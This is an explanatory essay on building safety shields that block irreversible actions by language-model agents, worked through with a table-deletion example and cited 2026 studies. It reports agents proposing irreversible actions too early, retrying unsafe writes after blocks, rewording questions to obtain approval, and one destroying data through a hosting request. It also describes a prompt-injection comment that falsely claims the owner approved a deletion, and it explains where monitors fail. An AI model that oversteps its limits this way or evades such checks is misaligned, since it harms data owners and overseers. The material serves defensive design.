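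*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example, a shield for a simulated lunar rover that follows a language model's plans. Removing a power module from a running unit permanently damages the connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth first. The shield records each fact as true, false or undecided. It lets the model try reversible actions on a guess, but blocks an irreversible action until it has recorded every condition for that action as true. In 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The shield blocked all 23. A looser rule, which blocked an action only if one of its conditions was known to be false, let through all 21 premature actions in 36 runs, and eight of them were harmful.

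### Choosing the hidden facts

The designer starts with the irreversible calls and asks which facts decide whether each one is safe. In the table example, the only irreversible call is "delete". It destroys data in L but not in T or B, so the first fact is whether the data is *restorable*. The second, which is new to the example, is whether the table's owner has *authorised* the deletion. Deleting is safe only if both are true.

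T and B can share the value "restorable" because the difference between them doesn't matter here. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) keeps a list of possible worlds and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Akewar and Ranjan prove that two worlds can count as one if the same actions are safe in both. For a shield that looks ahead, the two states must also respond in the same way to later calls. T and B do so here, but they wouldn't if a clean-up job could remove backups, since that would endanger B and not T.

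Leaving the true world off the shield's list of possible worlds is dangerous. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulator, 2.6% of episodes ended in an unsafe action when the list always included the true world. The rate rose to 10.1% when the list omitted it in about 10% of episodes. If the list leaves out the possibility that two systems share a storage volume, as they did at PocketOS, more checks can't make up for the omission.

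### Describing the tools

For each tool, the designer writes down what it can change and what its output can rule out. The agent also needs a new tool, "ask", which sends a question to the table's owner.

| Tool | What it can change | What its output can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| look | nothing | nothing, because either label can appear in any state |
| backup | can make the data restorable | nothing, because it returns "ok" even when it fails |
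| verify | nothing | "good" rules out *not restorable*, and "missing" rules out *restorable* |
| ask | nothing | "yes" rules out *not authorised*, and "no" rules out *authorised* |
| delete | removes the table | nothing |

The table contains no probabilities, but it has to include everything each tool might do. For example, if a new backup overwrote the previous one, a failed backup could destroy a good copy. The row for "backup" would then also have to list restorable data becoming unrestorable as a possible outcome.

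Company software often has side effects that don't appear in its output. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a system that uses recorded runs to guess the rules behind these side effects, tests its guesses through further calls and stores the ones it confirms. On a benchmark of business workflows, it raised the rate of safe task completion by 5 to 15 percentage points over the best rival method. A designer could use the same approach to fill in the table, but this wouldn't prove that they had found every side effect.

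### Tracking each fact

For each fact, the shield stores the set V of values that are still possible. This is {true}, {false} or, if the fact is unknown, {true, false}. When call a returns output o, the new set is

V′ = { v′ : a can turn some v in V into v′, and o is possible when the fact is v′ }

This is the update for belief supports, applied to one fact at a time. If V′ is empty, the output contradicts the tool descriptions, and the shield should pause the agent until someone finds the error.

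The shield allows "delete" only if both sets are {true}. Otherwise it blocks the call and names a tool that could settle each unknown fact. Here is a run in which the table starts in L:

| Call | Result | Restorable | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | unknown | unknown |
| 1. delete | blocked, try "verify" and "ask" | unknown | unknown |
| 2. verify | "missing" | false | unknown |
| 3. backup | "ok" | unknown | unknown |
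| 4. verify | "good" | true | unknown |
| 5. delete | blocked, try "ask" | true | unknown |
| 6. ask | "yes" | true | true |
| 7. delete | allowed | true | true |

The backup in call 3 changes "restorable" from false to unknown, because the backup may have failed. At call 5, the deletion could no longer destroy data for good, so the earlier version of the example would have allowed it. The shield still blocks it because nobody has asked the owner. If the owner had said "no" at call 6, the shield would have blocked the deletion permanently, and the agent should report this and stop.

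The trace does not include the agent's own opinion, so if the agent wrote that the table was obviously a test copy, both facts would stay unknown. Huang and colleagues apply the same rule to the rover's inventory record, which may be out of date. In 21,000 simulated trials with reliable sensors, the rover never took a harmful irreversible action, even when every entry in the record was false.

### Naming the right check

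A shield that only blocks actions would be much less useful than one that can also run checks. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulator, a shield that couldn't run checks completed 44.7% of tasks, while one allowed at most one check per task completed 95.1%. The rate of unsafe actions hardly changed. The simulator was simple, with three to six possible worlds and checks that were never wrong.

The message an agent receives after a block can also affect whether it retries the unsafe action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) blocked small language models from making database changes that had become unsafe. The models retried the unsafe change after 48.2% of blocks when the message contained only a notice that the record's version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried after 1.6% of blocks when the message contained the failed condition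 and the current value.

If several checks could settle the unknown facts, Huang and colleagues' shield picks the quickest set that the rover can finish in time. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, while a request to Earth takes about five minutes and must go out before Earth sets. They prove a minimum time that any shield of this kind must spend on checks before an irreversible action, and their rover spent only that minimum in 17 of 19 cases. A database agent without a deadline could ask the owner last, so that it never asks about tables that can't be restored.

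Reversible calls should pass without checks. Huang and colleagues also tried a strict rule that required every condition of every action to be known. It was just as safe in the trials with reliable sensors, but the median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 times under their own rule. The strict rule also sometimes left the rover stuck holding an item, because the rover needed an empty gripper to read a plate but couldn't put the item down until it had confirmed that the spot was free.

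### What separate tracking costs

If each of k facts can be true, false or unknown, the shield has to handle 3ᵏ combinations. Five facts give 243 combinations, compared with more than four billion possible belief supports. Storing the current combination takes ten bits for each table.

Tracking the facts separately saves resources because it discards information about how they are connected. With two facts there are 15 possible supports, but separate tracking can represent only nine of them and replaces each of the other six with a larger support.

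Suppose the designer had chosen "live" and "has a backup" instead of "restorable". When "verify" returns "good", the table may be a test copy without a backup or a live table with one, so both facts remain unknown. The shield treats every combination of the two as possible, including a live table without a backup, even though "good" rules that out. It would therefore block the deletion no matter how many times the agent called "verify". A designer can avoid this by choosing facts that a single check can settle.

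The larger support always contains the true one, so an action that is safe in every recorded combination is also safe in every combination that is really possible. The shield therefore still meets an avoid specification. But the added combinations can make a goal seem reachable when it isn't, as extra transitions can in the models of Carr and colleagues.

In the table example, the shield doesn't need to look ahead, because the agent can always stop without causing harm. The shield does need to look ahead in the data migration described earlier, and a program can do this by applying the same removal procedure to the much smaller set of combinations. Huang and colleagues check only the listed conditions of the proposed action, so a designer using their method would have to notice that the agent must know, before starting the migration, which server to stop, and write that condition by hand.

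### Tools whose effects nobody can list

A shell can run any program, so nobody can complete its row in the table. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans up and rebuilds a project. The same text that deletes only temporary files in one folder can delete the source code and its history in another, because a file there defines "clean" differently.

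The cautious description is that a shell command can change every fact, can cause any harm and rules nothing out. The shield would then block nearly every command. A better answer is to make the command reversible by running it on a copy first. Caper, the system of Wu and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and records what happens.
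3. It gives a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords or keys to a separate language model.
4. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In tests where ordinary-looking tools hid harmful behavior, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A belief-state shield could use the same report to update only the facts that the changed files affect.

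A snapshot can't undo effects outside the container, such as the damage the PocketOS agent did through a request to the hosting provider. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool for previewing shell scripts, faces the same limit because nobody can simulate how an arbitrary remote server will respond. The shell should therefore have no network access to the live database and no password for it. The agent would then have to use the separate "delete" tool, whose effects the designer has described.

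### Facts that change after the agent reads them

If the clean-up job from the earlier example can remove backups, the tool descriptions must allow for "restorable" becoming false between any two calls. The shield then never allows the deletion, even immediately after "verify" returns "good". Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nothing changes between a free sensor reading and the next action, but a shared database can change in that interval.

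The best remedy is to check the fact at the moment of the write. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the PostgreSQL database with sixteen operations, such as deleting an unused file or granting a role. In most trials, a second program changed something between the agent's read and its write. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit counter, didn't matter.

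| What the database checks as it writes | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Whether this record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Whether the conditions for the operation still hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking the conditions in a separate step just before the write was no better than not checking when the change came between the check and the write. Changes at random times rarely fell in that gap, and at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe.

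Checking the conditions worked best, but only for conditions that someone had written down. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards outside the list, such as a new job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete. The condition check missed all five every time, while the check for any change to the record stopped three of them. A designer who doubts that the list is complete may therefore prefer the second check, despite its extra blocks.

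The program that ran the read should supply the version number for such a check. When the language model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the model sometimes wrote a different number from the one it had seen. There were no unsafe writes when the number came from the program's own record.

The shield could attach its conditions about the table to the deletion and let the database test them, but the database can't test a backup stored in another system. The agent would first need to place a hold on the backup so that the clean-up job can't remove it, then call "verify", and release the hold only after the deletion. Zheng and colleagues found that this kind of coordination works between two tables of one database. When a new reference to a file arrived during its deletion, a condition alone failed in all 100 trials. A lock that both programs had to acquire prevented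 every unsafe deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

If no hold is possible, the shield can at least mark old facts as outdated. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, records the strength of the evidence for each fact separately from whether the source has since changed. It does not answer from an outdated fact, however strong the original evidence was, and it lists what the agent must reread. This works only when the system can detect that the source has changed.

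### Output that an attacker may have written

An attacker could write in a table comment that the table holds test data and that its owner has approved its deletion. If the shield accepted the comment as evidence, it would treat both claims as true.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a monitor that prevents a similar mistake. The monitor's state is the set of tools the agent may use. A trusted input, such as a message from the user, can add tools to the set. Reading untrusted content removes a fixed group of tools, regardless of the content. The monitor decides whether to allow the read without seeing the content.

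Dongol proves that this stops planted instructions from causing new leaks if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently removes every tool those instructions could use. The attacker then learns nothing about the user's data that the agent's original plan couldn't have revealed. The machine-checked proof covers agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted, and instructions that each trigger a single tool call. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't show that deletions or other destructive actions are safe.

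The rule carries over to hidden facts, however. Untrusted output may add possible values but must never remove any:

V ⊆ V′

The comment then leaves both facts unknown. An attacker may still get the model to propose the deletion, but nothing the attacker writes can make the shield allow a call it would otherwise have blocked.

A shield should trust specific fields in a tool's output rather than the whole tool, because trusted tools often repeat text that somebody else wrote. For example, "verify" might print a backup's name along with its status, and an attacker may have chosen the name, so the shield should rely only on the status. *Trident* (2026) describes a shield that records the tool, record and field from which each value came. A payment must use an account number from a trusted vendor record, so an account number in an email doesn't qualify, even if the email looks genuine.

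The shield makes some tasks impossible. If the only evidence that a table is disposable is a wiki page anyone can edit, the shield will block the deletion until a trusted source confirms that the table is disposable.

### Facts that only a person or a judge can supply

Only the owner can say whether a deletion is authorised, and the answer must apply to one exact call. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, but the monitor then permits the next message whatever its content. An instruction planted in the email makes the agent send Alice's private data first, which uses up the approval, so her reply is never sent. If the approval covered only the exact reply, the monitor would block the private data.

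The "yes" in the trace should therefore specify the table and permit one deletion, after which "authorised" becomes unknown again. It must also reach the shield through a channel the agent can't write to, or the agent could approve its own call.

An owner may say "yes" without thinking. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission requests in Claude Code. The shield can establish only that the owner approved this call, not that they understood the question. The designer should therefore define "authorised" to mean that the owner approved the call, so that a "yes" settles whether it is authorised. The guarantee then doesn't cover an owner who approves a mistaken call.

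Since people can't answer every question, a designer may want a language model to judge whether the user's original request authorised the deletion. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, note that specifications for agents may include conditions that a fallible model has to decide, such as whether food is rotten. If the judge sometimes says "yes" wrongly, a "yes" can't rule out that the deletion was unauthorised, so a strict shield would still block every deletion. The designer can safely let the judge refuse calls or pass them to a person, but letting it approve them means accepting some risk.

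Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, gives a simple limit for that risk. Qu's planner keeps observed facts apart from a model's predictions and commits to a plan only on the basis of observed facts. If the recorded value of fact p is wrong with probability at most ε(p), then

Pr(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p), summed over the facts the agent has checked

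For the table, suppose the recorded result of "verify" is wrong at most 0.1% of the time and the judge's answer at most 5%. Then an allowed deletion is unsafe with probability at most 5.1%. The error rates must apply to the answers the shield acts on, so an agent that rewords its question until it gets a "yes" breaks the guarantee. The shield should send the judge the user's own request and accept only one answer per call.

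Occasional sensor errors did little harm on the simulated rover. Huang and colleagues found no harmful irreversible actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, and four in 1,000 trials at 10%. Most wrong readings didn't concern a condition for an irreversible action. But these errors were independent of one another, whereas a judge that misunderstands a request once will probably misunderstand it again.
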